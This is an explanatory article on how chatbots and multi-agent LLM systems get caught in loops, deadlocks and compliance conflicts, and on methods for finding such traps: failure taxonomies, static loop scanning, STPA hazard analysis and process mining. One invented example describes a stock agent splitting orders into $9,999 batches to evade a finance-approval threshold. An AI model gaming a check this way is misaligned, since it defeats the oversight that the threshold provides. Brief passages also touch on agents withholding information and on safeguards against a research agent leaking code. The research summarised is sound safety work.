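Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests. In each round it either resolves a request or asks the customer to try again. For 900,000 routine requests, the chance of a resolution is 0.8 in every round. For the other 100,000, which are unusual in some way, it is 0.01. (These numbers are invented.)

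In the first round the chatbot resolves 720,000 routine requests and 1,000 unusual ones, or 72.1% of the total. A manager who sees only this figure might assume that every attempt has a 0.721 chance of success. The share still open after ten rounds would then be 0.279¹⁰, or about three requests in a million. The true share is

0.9 × 0.2¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.09,

which is about 90,000 requests in a million.

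| Rounds | Still open, if every attempt had the average chance | Actually still open | Unusual requests among those still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 279,000 | 279,000 | 35% |
| 2 | 78,000 | 134,000 | 73% |
| 3 | 22,000 | 104,000 | 93% |
| 5 | 1,700 | 95,000 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 3 | 90,000 | over 99.9% |

The manager could notice the mistake early by looking at each round separately. The second round resolves 52% of the requests that reach it, the third 22% and the fifth only 2%. If every request had the same chance of being resolved, these percentages would all be about 72%.

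The unusual requests, like the tickets with a one-in-fifty chance of review, are strictly speaking delayed rather than trapped. But the average wait is 100 rounds, and few customers would try that many times.

Real agents' chances of success also vary from problem to problem. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three attempts to diagnose each of 35 computer-system failures. An agent using the model Kimi K2 found the cause at least once for 48.6% of the failures and at least twice for 28.6%. If all the failures had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the first figure would imply a 20% chance of success per attempt, and the agent would have succeeded at least twice for only about 10% of the failures. The actual share was nearly three times as high, so some failures must have been much easier for the agent than others.

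Each of those attempts also started from scratch. In a conversation, the model rereads its failed answers before trying again, so its retries may be even less independent than those attempts were.

### Repetition and knowing when to stop

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and Pan, 2025) is the main study of how groups of AI agents fail. It presents MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. The study's final version covers 1,642 traces, or records of complete runs, in which human experts and OpenAI's o1 model labelled the failures. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.88 with each other, and o1 scored 0.77 with the experts.

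MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories:

| Category | Failure modes, with their share of all labelled failures |
|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | repeating steps 15.7%; not recognising when to stop 12.4%; disobeying the task 11.8%; losing the conversation history 2.8%; disobeying the assigned role 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | acting against its own stated reasoning 13.2%; drifting off the task 7.4%; not asking for clarification 6.8%; restarting the conversation 2.2%; ignoring another agent 1.9%; withholding information 0.8% |
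| Checking the result (23.5%) | checking incorrectly 9.1%; checking too little or not at all 8.2%; stopping too early 6.2% |

Repeating steps is the most common type of failure, accounting for 15.7% of failures, or 28.1% together with not recognising when to stop. These are percentages of failures, not of runs, so they don't show how many runs contained a loop.

The 14 percentages that Jha and colleagues report for their own agents match MAST's to the decimal place. This suggests that the numbers came from MAST, so they don't count as independent confirmation.

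Their comparison of successful and failed runs does add something new. With the model Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps were common in both groups, appearing in 71% of one and 59% of the other, though the wording leaves it unclear which is which. Incorrect checking distinguished the groups much better, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

Jha and colleagues suggest that some repetition may be a natural part of exploring a problem. But they also report that most repeated tool calls reran a failed call without correcting it, and they found no case where going back over the same data helped. The agents were apparently wasting steps and often succeeding anyway. In a post written with IBM, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction, classing not knowing when to stop as fatal and messy behaviour that can still lead to success as benign.

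Deciding when a group of agents should stop can be hard, because agents change their answers. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents that answer a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13. A program that stops at the first majority would return 17, which is wrong. After the agents read each other's reasoning, one switches and the majority answer becomes 13, which is right. Running a fixed number of rounds doesn't work well either. On average, agents settled school-level problems in 2.0 rounds and harder competition problems in 4.1, so fixing the number at four would waste effort on many easy problems and cut off some hard ones.

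Developers also report endless loops. For *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected 22,848 closed reports from 21 projects and kept 944 that concerned several agents working together. The largest category, at 22.0%, was problems with coordinating and running the agents. It includes "infinite execution loop" and "termination failure", in which the agents continue after they should have stopped. One user wrote that "tasks repeat in a loop, aggregator never runs, process never completes".

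These loops were not the most common problem in that category, though. Failed handoffs between agents and steps running in the wrong order made up about half of it.

Another frequent complaint was that information disappeared when one agent handed over to the next, which could cause a loop. If a support agent has no record that a customer has already tried the identity check, it will probably suggest the check again.

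### Loops without an effective limit

Hou and colleagues built a tool called IAL-Scan, published in July 2026, to search programs for what they call *infinite agentic loops*. They define these as paths that can keep triggering model calls, tools, other agents or workflow steps without an effective limit. IAL-Scan reads the program's code without running it. It works in three stages:

1. It lists the program's loops, model calls, limits and exits, including connections that a framework makes behind the scenes.
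2. It draws these as a diagram and looks for groups of steps that lead back to each other.
3. For each group, it works out what decides whether the loop continues, and whether a limit covers the whole loop.

The last stage is needed because a program can contain a limit that doesn't stop the loop. Suppose one agent writes a report in at most ten turns, and another reviews it and sends it back until it is good enough. The limit of ten guarantees that each draft gets finished, but the reviewer can still send drafts back forever. IAL-Scan checks whether the limit also applies to the outer loop. If the only exit depends on what a model writes, IAL-Scan doesn't count that exit as a limit.

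One of the faults was in a virtual assistant whose code the chip company NVIDIA has published. The relevant loop works like this:

1. The program sends the conversation to a model, along with the tools the model can request.
2. If the model returns some text or requests a tool, the program passes on the result and the loop ends.
3. If the model returns nothing usable, the program adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and goes back to step 1.

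Trying again is reasonable if the empty reply was a random glitch. But if something in the conversation caused it, the next attempt may fail again, because it uses the same conversation with one more line. Like the unusual requests in the earlier example, such a conversation could have a low chance of leaving the loop in every round. The program has no limit on attempts or time, so the user could be left waiting while the operator pays for each call.

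Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public projects. It found 340 suspicious loops, and a language model narrowed these down to 74. Two of the researchers inspected all 74 and confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects. The other six loops did have limits, but in places the tool couldn't easily interpret, such as a framework's default setting.

The 47 projects are about 0.7% of the total. The real share is probably higher, since a comparison with other methods found seven faults that IAL-Scan had missed. But "confirmed" means the researchers read the code and found no effective limit, so some of these loops may never have run out of control in practice. In 26 of the 68 cases, the model's output controlled when the loop ended. Many of the others involved tools that kept failing and triggering retries.

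IAL-Scan also leaves out loops that can be recognized only from the meaning of the text, such as the one between the locked-out customers and the chatbot. The chatbot's program finishes normally each time it sends a reply. The customer then writes again and gets the same link in different words. In the code this looks like many short, successful runs, because the customer keeps the loop going.

### Polite loops and compliance deadlocks

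In October 2026, Nakatsu and Wang studied loops of this kind in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*. In a *polite loop*, an agent writes a fluent and relevant message, the other side rejects it, and the agent tries the same approach again in new words.

In the experiment, three agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote sales messages and voted on which to send to a simulated executive. Another language model wrote the executive's replies, but fixed rules determined the executive's decisions. In the basic version, the executive agreed to a meeting only if a single message both mentioned overworked analysts and offered extra research capacity. The agents did not know the exact rule.

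With ordinary sales instructions, the agents got no meetings in five runs. Nakatsu and Wang then added written principles that pointed towards the right approach, and an agent that planned each message. With these additions, the agents got a meeting in three of ten runs, each time with the first message. In the other seven runs, they kept trying variations until a loop detector stopped them after four messages. Retries seem to have been less likely to succeed than first attempts, although ten runs are too few to establish this.

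A *compliance deadlock* is a conflict between two rules in which one side will continue only if the agent does something it must refuse to do. In a harder version of the experiment, the executive demanded that the agents follow a link to a confidentiality agreement. Their instructions prohibited this, so they correctly refused, and the conversation could not move on.

Nakatsu and Wang report that agents relying on the language models alone escaped this deadlock in none of five runs, whereas a fixed recovery procedure escaped in all five. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because each model-only run ended as soon as the deadlock was detected, so the models had no chance to find another way out.

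Customers could run into the same kind of conflict if they use an AI assistant to deal with a company. Suppose the company's chatbot won't discuss an account until it receives a security code, and the assistant has instructions never to share security codes. Both rules protect the customer from fraud, but together they prevent the assistant from getting help.

### Identical agents that block each other

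Agents can also get stuck when they compete for the same resources. For example, two agents might each need a customer's payment and delivery records to correct an order, but each has reserved one record and is waiting for the other.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with a classic puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at once, each has one fork and nobody can eat.

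In the experiment, five copies of a language model played the philosophers. Each game lasted up to 30 steps, and at each step a copy could pick up the left fork, pick up the right fork, put down what it held, or wait. The copies could not exchange messages in this version. Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran 20 or 30 games for each model and compared the results with those of philosophers who moved at random.

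| Player | Deadlock when all act at once | Deadlock when they take turns |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 13.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0% |

Random players probably did so well when acting at once because they rarely all made the same move. Copies of one model see similar situations and tend to respond similarly, so a move that would be sensible for one can block them all when they all make it. The two telephones that kept ringing each other at the same moment had the same problem. A company that uses the same model for several parts of its service could therefore face more of these conflicts than if it used different models.

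The samples were small, so the plausible range for GPT-5.2 is wide, from 11% to 47%, and overlaps with the range for random moves. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The benchmark's definition of deadlock is also broad. It includes any moment when all the forks are in use and nobody can eat, even though a player could still put a fork down. Games that ran out of time also count, so Claude Opus 4.5 did badly even when the players took turns, because it often chose to wait. Avoiding deadlock also didn't guarantee more meals. When everyone acted at once, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 all ate more meals per step than the random players.

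### Costs to operators and harm to users

Most of this research concerns problems for the people running the agents. Of the 68 faults that Hou and colleagues confirmed, 65 could run up large bills for model calls, and 65 could slow or block the model's responses to other requests. Nakatsu and Wang measured model calls and the amount of text processed. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) mentions a catalogue of 63 documented incidents with agents in real use, including runaway loops, unlimited retries and overspent budgets.

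MAST and *DPBench* are about whether agents work together successfully, regardless of who is affected when they fail. The reports that Rehman and colleagues studied come from people who build or use agent software. A customer stuck with a company's chatbot is unlikely to know which project it runs on, let alone report a fault there.

None of these studies counted people who couldn't get a request resolved. Some of the faults could clearly affect them, such as the virtual assistant that keeps trying to produce a reply. Others would mostly affect the operator, such as an agent that repeats a search ten times before giving the right answer. Polite loops are the most relevant to trapped customers, but the only evidence for them here comes from simulated sales conversations.

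### What language models can improve

Language models can also help people get out of loops, because they can understand a problem that a menu has no option for. A locked-out customer might write, "My old number belongs to someone else now." A menu that offers only "send a code" and "open a ticket" can't use this information, but a language model can recognise that another code won't help and record the reason. The company could then count the 2,000 owners whose situation its records previously didn't show.

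Models can also sometimes resolve a conflict by discussing it. In *DPBench*, three rounds of messages before each move reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's deadlock rate from 90% to zero in 20 games, although a single round made almost no difference. The players did what they said they would about 76% of the time.

Discussion can also improve answers. Ruan and colleagues found that the small model Llama 3.1-8B went from 43% to 79% correct on a general knowledge test after it received other models' answers. The stronger model DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 62% to 63%. Much of Llama's gain may have come from adopting another model's better answers.

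In these experiments, the agents could carry out whatever solution they reached. The locked-out customers' chatbot can't unlock accounts, and letting it do so would help thieves, who can also claim that their old number belongs to someone else. The chatbot would need to pass the case to someone who can check the customer's identity another way and has the authority to restore the account.

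## How does safety engineering handle harm that no part caused?

A chatbot can pass a case to someone with the authority to decide it only if somebody has designed that handover into the whole service. Aircraft and spacecraft engineers have faced a similar problem for decades, because accidents can happen even when every part works. They have developed methods to look for such accidents in advance, and one of them fits the locked-account example well.

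### Accidents without a broken part

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson distinguishes two kinds of accident. In a *component failure accident*, a part breaks, such as a valve or a wire. In a *component interaction accident*, the *STPA Primer* explains, the harm comes from a flawed design or from unsafe interactions between parts that are all still working.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars parked on a moving ferry do just that, so the device disabled the rental cars. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Nothing was wrong with the ferries, and the device worked as its makers intended.

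The best-known case is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never sent a signal from the surface. Sensors in its legs were supposed to detect the ground so that the software could switch off the descent engines at once. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the sensors typically gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. The engineers knew this and required the software to ignore such signals, but the written requirement did not mention the unfolding of the legs, and the programmers did not allow for it properly. As a result, the software probably shut down the engines at a height of 40 metres, when it began to use the sensor data, and the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

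This case is less clear-cut than the ferries. The JPL Special Review Board, from the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, had no data from the descent but little doubt about the cause. Its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) also found that the software "did not behave in the manner intended". So whether every part met its requirements depends on whether that means the requirements as written or as the engineers intended them. Testing could have exposed the difference, but according to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001), no test plan required checking that the software was immune to brief false signals, and nobody repeated the full test of the legs after correcting some wiring.

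Before the landing, a team of more than 50 experts had included this failure in a *fault tree*, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the events that could cause it. But the contractor's description of the software and its testing reassured them.

### Safety as a matter of control

Engineers traditionally divide a system into parts, estimate how likely each part is to fail, and combine those estimates. Leveson and Thomas point out that this works only if the parts operate independently and behave the same way alone as they do together.

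The locked accounts show how wrong the estimate can be when failures aren't independent. Suppose the company's staff resolve 95% of all tickets, most of them from customers with working accounts, and the identity check fails for 2% of the 100,000 locked-out owners. An analyst who treated the two failures as independent would expect 5% of those 2,000 owners, or 100, to get stuck at both steps. The real number is 2,000, because every owner who fails the identity check also gets stuck at the ticket.

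Leveson's alternative, set out in the book *Engineering a Safer World*, is a model of how accidents happen called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as an *emergent property*, one that arises from how the parts interact, so someone has to control those interactions. If every airline chose its own landing times, too many planes might arrive in Chicago at 5 pm. Air traffic control keeps them apart, even if some have to take a slower route.

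A *controller* in this model can be a person, a program or an organisation. It sends commands, or *control actions*, to whatever it controls, and receives *feedback* about the results. It also relies on a *process model*, its picture of the current situation. If that picture is wrong, an accident can happen even when the controller follows its rules perfectly. The process model in the lander's software showed the spacecraft on the ground when it was still 40 metres up.

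The company in the example has nothing like air traffic control. Each of its four teams looks after its own set of figures, and nobody is responsible for making sure that a locked-out owner gets a decision.

### Analysing the locked accounts

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a four-step procedure based on the model. It starts with the *losses* that people with a stake in the system want to prevent. These can include harms other than injury, and lost customer satisfaction is among the handbook's examples. For the locked accounts, it is enough to consider two losses, an owner losing an account and a thief gaining one.

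The analyst then lists the *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions:

- H1: An owner is locked out and has no route to a decision.
- H2: Somebody other than the owner controls an account.

"An account is locked" would not count as a hazard, because the company sometimes has to lock accounts. Similarly, Leveson and Thomas exclude "aircraft in flight", since nobody would build aircraft if flight had to be prevented. "The customer has a new phone number" doesn't count either, because it is part of the environment, which the company can't control, like the wind around a nuclear power plant. The analyst has to assume the worst about it.

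Reversing a hazard gives a constraint that the system must satisfy. For H1, the constraint is that every locked-out owner must have a route to a decision. The hazards an analyst identifies depend on whose losses the analyst includes. A company that listed only losses from fraud would never identify H1, and might find nothing wrong with the ticket rule.

In the second step, the analyst draws the *control structure*, a diagram that shows who controls what. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. For the four automated components, it would contain the following:

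| Controller | Control actions | Feedback it receives | Assumption in its process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud classifier | lock the account | details of the login | a high score probably means a thief |
| Identity check | send a code, restore the account | whether someone enters the right code | the owner still has the number on file |
| Chatbot | give a link, open a ticket | the customer's messages | the check or the ticket will settle the matter |
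| Ticket rule | close the ticket | whether a verified reply arrives within 14 days | a customer who doesn't reply no longer needs help |

Leveson and Thomas say that just drawing this structure can make flaws obvious, and two of the flaws they mention appear here. In the first, feedback goes to a controller that has no power to act on it. Customers tell the chatbot that the identity check is no use to them, but the chatbot can't unlock an account. In the second, a controller acts without the feedback it needs to choose that action safely, as the ticket rule does.

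The third step is to look for *unsafe control actions*. A control action can lead to a hazard in four ways:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't provide it | The identity check does not restore the account when the owner no longer has the phone | H1 |
| The controller provides it in the wrong situation | The identity check restores the account when a stranger with the owner's old number enters the code | H2 |
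| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The ticket rule closes a ticket before anyone with authority has considered the case | H1 |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The lock stays on indefinitely when the person locked out is the owner | H1 |

The second row shows that the assumption locking out the owner could also give someone else access, a danger the company's own tests had missed.

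An analyst must not leave out a row just because a safeguard exists, since the safeguard might not work. Otherwise the team behind the identity check could have dismissed the first row by arguing that customers without the phone can open a ticket.

Leveson and Thomas say that the four types provably cover every way a command can be wrong. But the analyst still has to think of the situations, and one who doesn't think of a changed phone number could fill in all four rows and miss the trap.

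### The missing feedback

The last step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe control action could happen. A part may have failed. If no part failed, the rule itself may be flawed, another controller may have sent a bad command, or the process model may not match reality.

In one scenario for the ticket rule, the process model is wrong because it treats a case as abandoned when the owner is silent, even though the owner had no way to reply.

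The handbook warns about controllers that "assume a default value in lieu of feedback". A customer's silence could mean that the problem has gone away, the customer has given up, the message went to spam, or the customer has no way to reply. The ticket rule responds to all four in the same way because the system isn't designed to collect the reason.

One remedy would be to include a link in the automatic request that customers who cannot verify their accounts could use without logging in. A thief could click it too, so the click should send the ticket to an employee without unlocking anything.

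STPA also covers commands that are correct but go to the wrong place, such as a code that reaches a stranger. The company accurately records that it sent the code, but it gets no feedback on whether the owner received it.

The formal check of the same process found the trap only after someone added the phone to the diagram. STPA can't prove that a service has no traps, but its questions about assumptions and feedback give the analyst a reason to ask about the phone.

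### How much does STPA find?

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older techniques, their method, STPA, found all the causes the others did and many more, at a much lower cost. They say that in some cases the system had already had an accident the analysts hadn't heard about, and only STPA found its cause.

But Leveson and Thomas advocate the method, and the handbook refers readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops for details of some of these comparisons. Such comparisons are also hard to make fair. Analysts who believe in STPA may apply it more carefully than other methods, and a longer list of scenarios may just contain more unimportant ones.

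A fault tree, one of the older methods the handbook criticises, identified the cause of the Mars Polar Lander's failure. This is evidence against the strongest form of the handbook's claim, that analysing a system by breaking it into parts cannot identify such causes. After the fault tree identified the cause, the experts accepted a description of the software that did not match how it behaved. An STPA team could make the same mistake, because it also depends on what people say about the system.

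Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites a trial at Google as evidence that the method can produce useful results quickly. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects and estimated that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for so little work, but the estimate was made with hindsight, and the trial does not show what two engineers using another method would have found.

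The results also depend on the analysts' skill. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) advises that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal way to write loss scenarios, partly because newcomers may get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

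The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic than Leveson. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are *interactively complex*, meaning their parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. They are also *tightly coupled*, meaning one step follows another with so little slack that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity.

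A group of researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that seemed to run such systems with remarkably few accidents, which they called *high-reliability organisations*. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. They attributed the good records to constant training, overlapping checks, and letting whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank. On an aircraft carrier, even the most junior person on the flight deck can halt operations.

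The two sides are hard to reconcile because Perrow predicted eventual accidents, not frequent ones. A few good decades on an aircraft carrier do not refute that, but a prediction with no time limit is also difficult to test. In 2009, Leveson and three colleagues took a position between the two. They thought Perrow was right about the difficulty but too pessimistic about what engineers could do, and that the Berkeley group had oversimplified the problem.

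Customer pipelines are tightly coupled in some of Perrow's senses but not in others. They are loosely coupled in that a ticket can wait two weeks without causing an accident, and an employee could step in at any point. Perrow classed welfare agencies as complex but loosely coupled. But the steps in the locked-account example have a fixed order, since customers must verify themselves before they can reply, and there is only one way to verify. Perrow counted both the fixed order and the single method as signs of tight coupling.

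Perrow worried mainly about speed. The accounting agent that made 15,000 calls in under an hour is much closer to the kind of accident he had in mind than the case of the 2,000 owners. The company has months to notice those owners but lacks the feedback that would show they are stuck.

Automation can also make a loosely coupled service more tightly coupled. A clerk who sees that a form makes no sense for a particular customer may find another way to help, but a system that follows fixed rules can offer only the alternatives somebody has built into it. Letting the best-informed person decide would have helped at Apple, where the support staff had Buttfield-Addison's receipt but no power to reopen the account.

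### Applying these methods to AI

Mylius argues for using STPA on the most capable AI models and the systems around them. A company that offers such a model surrounds it with input filters, output monitors, identity checks, content moderation and emergency procedures. These could interact in ways that nobody would notice by studying each one alone. Mylius reviewed the leading companies' published safety frameworks in 2025 and found mentions of workshops and internal discussions, but no systematic method for finding hazards.

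In a demonstration, Mylius analyzed an AI company's safeguards against its own research agent leaking code and found causes that an earlier outline of the safety argument had not spelled out. Mylius says other systematic methods might have found the same causes. All six losses listed in the demonstration were the company's own, but Mylius says a full analysis may include other people's losses.

Researchers are also using language models to carry out the analysis. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using these models to help engineers draft unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, which could matter because the work takes time. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes cost as the main obstacle to wider use of this kind of analysis, which fits poorly with the handbook's claim that STPA is cheap.

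A tool of this sort is itself a pipeline, which may contain a language model, programs that validate the model's output, a voting system, a gate that controls which results are released, and an engineer on call. A hazard analysis normally examines an aircraft or a medical pump and leaves out the software that helped produce the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* therefore applies STPA to the tool, treating each of the pipeline's components as a controller.

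Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, take a more experimental approach. Their report, which the Australian government supported, covers groups of AI agents that a single organisation sets up and controls. Its premise is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". It describes six ways in which a group can fail:

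- One agent's error spreads to others that rely on its work.
- Agents misunderstand each other, lose information or get caught in conversational loops.
- Agents built on similar models all fail on the same input.
- Agents agree with each other's mistakes and so reinforce them.
- An agent acts without allowing for what the others know or are about to do.
- Agents that each pursue their own target make the overall result worse.

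The report illustrates the last of these with an invented shop. A stock agent has to keep products available, and a cash agent has to avoid tying up money in unsold goods. The stock agent orders three months' extra stock. The cash agent delays the orders, so the stock agent marks them all as critical. The cash agent then requires the finance chief's approval for any order over $10,000, and the stock agent splits its orders into batches of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the shop loses its bulk discounts and swings unpredictably between too much stock and too little. An STPA analyst would see two controllers giving conflicting commands to the same process, with nobody above them to settle the conflict.

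Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages: simulations, an isolated but realistic environment, a small trial with extra supervision, and finally full use with monitoring. This lets a company find problems while the damage is still small and reversible.

The report has two limits that matter for trapped customers. It focuses on how agents interact and says little about the people they serve. It also assumes that one organisation controls all the agents, which excludes cases like the email provider and the phone company that each relied on the other.

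Because no simulation matches reality exactly, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If 1% of simulated cases failed and the factor was three, the company would plan for a 3% failure rate. But if every simulated customer still had their phone, none would get trapped, and the estimate would be zero even after multiplying. Reid and colleagues warn against relying on normal conditions to reveal rare failures, and recommend disrupting the simulation on purpose, for example by making a tool unavailable. To test for locked accounts, the tester would have to take away the simulated customer's phone.

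## How are loops found and broken in a running service?

A running service's records can show where people get caught in loops. Companies already hold much of the data they need, because business software usually adds a line to an *event log* whenever a case moves to another step.

### Rebuilding a case from its records

*Process mining* uses event logs to work out how a process really runs. Each line of the log must include at least the case, the step and the time. A program sorts the lines by case and then by time to find the path each case took. It then combines the paths into a map, with a count on each arrow between steps. An analyst can search the paths for cases that keep returning to the same step or the same team.

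The result depends on what the analyst treats as a case. In the invented company, 2,000 locked-out customers each open two tickets a month, which adds up to 48,000 tickets a year. If each ticket is a case, the map shows 48,000 straight paths from "opened" to "closed", and no loop. The loop appears when each customer is a case, because the map then shows 2,000 people who each came back to "locked out" 24 times. The company can draw this second map only if every ticket records which account it concerns.

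### What the Volvo log showed

In 2013 the organisers of an annual process-mining contest published a log from Volvo IT Belgium, part of the vehicle maker's computing division. *Business Process Intelligence Challenge 2013*, by van Dongen, Weber and colleagues, lists 7,554 incidents (reports that something in a computer service had gone wrong) and 65,533 events in the log. Volvo wanted to know, among other things, how often its support teams passed cases back and forth, which it called "ping pong". The teams were people, but the same method works for automated components.

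In *BPIC’13*, Dudok and van den Brand counted a case as ping pong if it changed teams at least four times, since a normal referral to a specialist might need two changes. They found 670 such cases, or 9% of all 7,554. But they had looked only at the 6,702 cases that began with a first-line team, so 10% is fairer.

Of the 670 cases, 354 involved four or more teams, and the other 316 bounced between two or three. Dudok and van den Brand suspect that the 354 cases arrived with poor information, so each team guessed where to send them next. They think that bouncing between two or three teams usually means the teams disagree about whose job it is. Cases with more handovers took longer to resolve on average. One changed hands 20 times, 16 of them between the same two teams, and took over a year. Those two teams may have been communicating only by reassigning the ticket.

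Other entrants counted differently. *BPI Challenge 2013*, by Van den Spiegel, Dieltjens and Blevi, found that the first team solved 49% of cases, while 23.5% moved once and 27% moved at least twice. The winning entry, *Process Mining-based Understanding and Analysis of Volvo IT’s Incident and Problem Management*, by Kang, Kang and colleagues, ignored log lines that named a new team before anyone there had accepted the case from the queue. *Analysis of the Volvo IT Incident and Problem Handling Processes*, by Paszkiewicz and Picard, reported "little localized ping-pong behavior", which may mean only that no small group of teams was responsible.

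A case that returns to someone who handled it earlier isn't necessarily stuck. In *A Sequence Analytics Approach for Detecting Handoff Patterns in Workflows* (Kumar and Thummadi, 2017), medium-impact cases that passed through three people took 10.4 days on average, while those that then went back to the first person took 7.6. Kumar and Thummadi suggest that the first person may have been coordinating the work. But part of the difference came from how long the system waited before closing cases that staff had already resolved. For low-impact cases, the two averages were almost the same, at 10.8 and 10.5 days.

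The log is a poor place to look for real traps, because nearly every case in it had ended. Van den Spiegel and colleagues found that 7,533 of the 7,554 cases finished between 2 May and 1 June 2012, and concluded that the download had probably left out cases that closed earlier. A case that nobody had touched for months would probably be missing too.

This selection can also create false trends. Kumar and Thummadi noticed that cases opened later took less time, and attributed this to learning. But if nearly every case ended in May, the same trend would appear without any learning, because a case opened in January must have taken at least three months and one opened in May must have been quick.

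### Customers who give up

After Volvo's staff marked a case as resolved, the user was supposed to confirm that the solution worked. If the user didn't, the system closed the case after seven days. Dudok and van den Brand found that 66.9% of the 5,573 cases that went through this step took more than seven days to close, so probably nobody had confirmed those solutions. Most of these users may have had a working computer and no reason to reply, but a user who had given up would have left the same record.

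Volvo also stopped the clock while a case was waiting for the user. Dudok and van den Brand estimated that staff met the target time in 67.2% of cases, or 78.4% if waiting time was excluded. They suspected staff of using the "waiting" status to improve their figures, because the 843 cases that met the target only when waiting time was excluded had unusually long waits. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a case could be in that group only if its wait was long enough to bring it within the target. Whatever the staff's motives, time spent waiting for a user who can't reply doesn't count against the team on this measure.

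A trap also becomes harder to recognise as people give up, because the number of open tickets can keep falling after the number of people locked out has levelled off. Suppose half of the customers still trying give up each time their tickets close. Of the original 2,000, 1,000 open a second ticket, 500 a third, and about 60 a sixth. After ten weeks, the queue looks like that of a slow service that has nearly caught up, although all 2,000 accounts are still locked.

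A company can avoid this mistake by linking each request to what finally happened. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) describes a similar gap in the records of AI coding agents. None of the data sources it examined linked individual requests to completed tasks, so a change that made each request cheaper could look like a saving even if users needed more attempts. The company with the locked accounts could list every account locked for over a month and mail letters to a random sample of the owners. Unlike the login records, the replies would show how many of those owners were stuck.

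### Loops between organisations

Target sent the customer to Apple, and Apple sent him back to Target. In either company's records, he would look like someone with an ordinary question that belonged elsewhere. Anyone trying to see that he had been sent in a circle would need both sets of records.

Kwantes and Kleijn (2026), in *Cross-organisational Process Mining from Message Logs*, explain why this seldom happens. Organisations are often reluctant to disclose their logs, and even with all the logs it can be hard to tell which entries belong to the same case. They instead use the messages that organisations send each other, which the companies carrying them often record anyway. Each message includes a case identifier, such as an order number. The method orders events within an organisation by that organisation's own clock. Between organisations, it relies on each message being sent before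 it arrives, so the clocks don't have to agree.

This suits banks and suppliers, which exchange messages in standard formats. It would not have helped the customer with the stolen phone, because her email provider and her phone company never wrote to each other about her. They shared no case number, and she was the only person who knew about both requests. An ombudsman who collected many such complaints might notice the pattern, but only after people had got stuck.

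### Tests with simulated customers

A company can also look for loops before real customers fall into them, by simulating conversations in which a language model plays the customer. The model follows instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The AI company Sierra released a benchmark in 2025, tau2-bench, that tests customer-service agents this way. It mainly checks whether the agent has made the right changes to the company's database by the end of the conversation.

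*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reconstructed a map from tau2-bench conversations with an airline's agent and found two loops. In one, the agent looked up bookings and flights. In the other, the agent and the customer exchanged messages. This second loop lasted an average of 2.8 turns in successful conversations and 4.2 in failed ones. A long conversation is therefore a warning sign, but it could also mean the request was difficult.

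Loops are also hard to spot because an agent can word the same request in many ways. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a tool that groups replies by what they do, such as asking for confirmation, and builds a graph from the groups. The tool needs only the conversations, not the agent's code. Such a graph could help expose a polite loop, because the reworded messages would fall into the same group.

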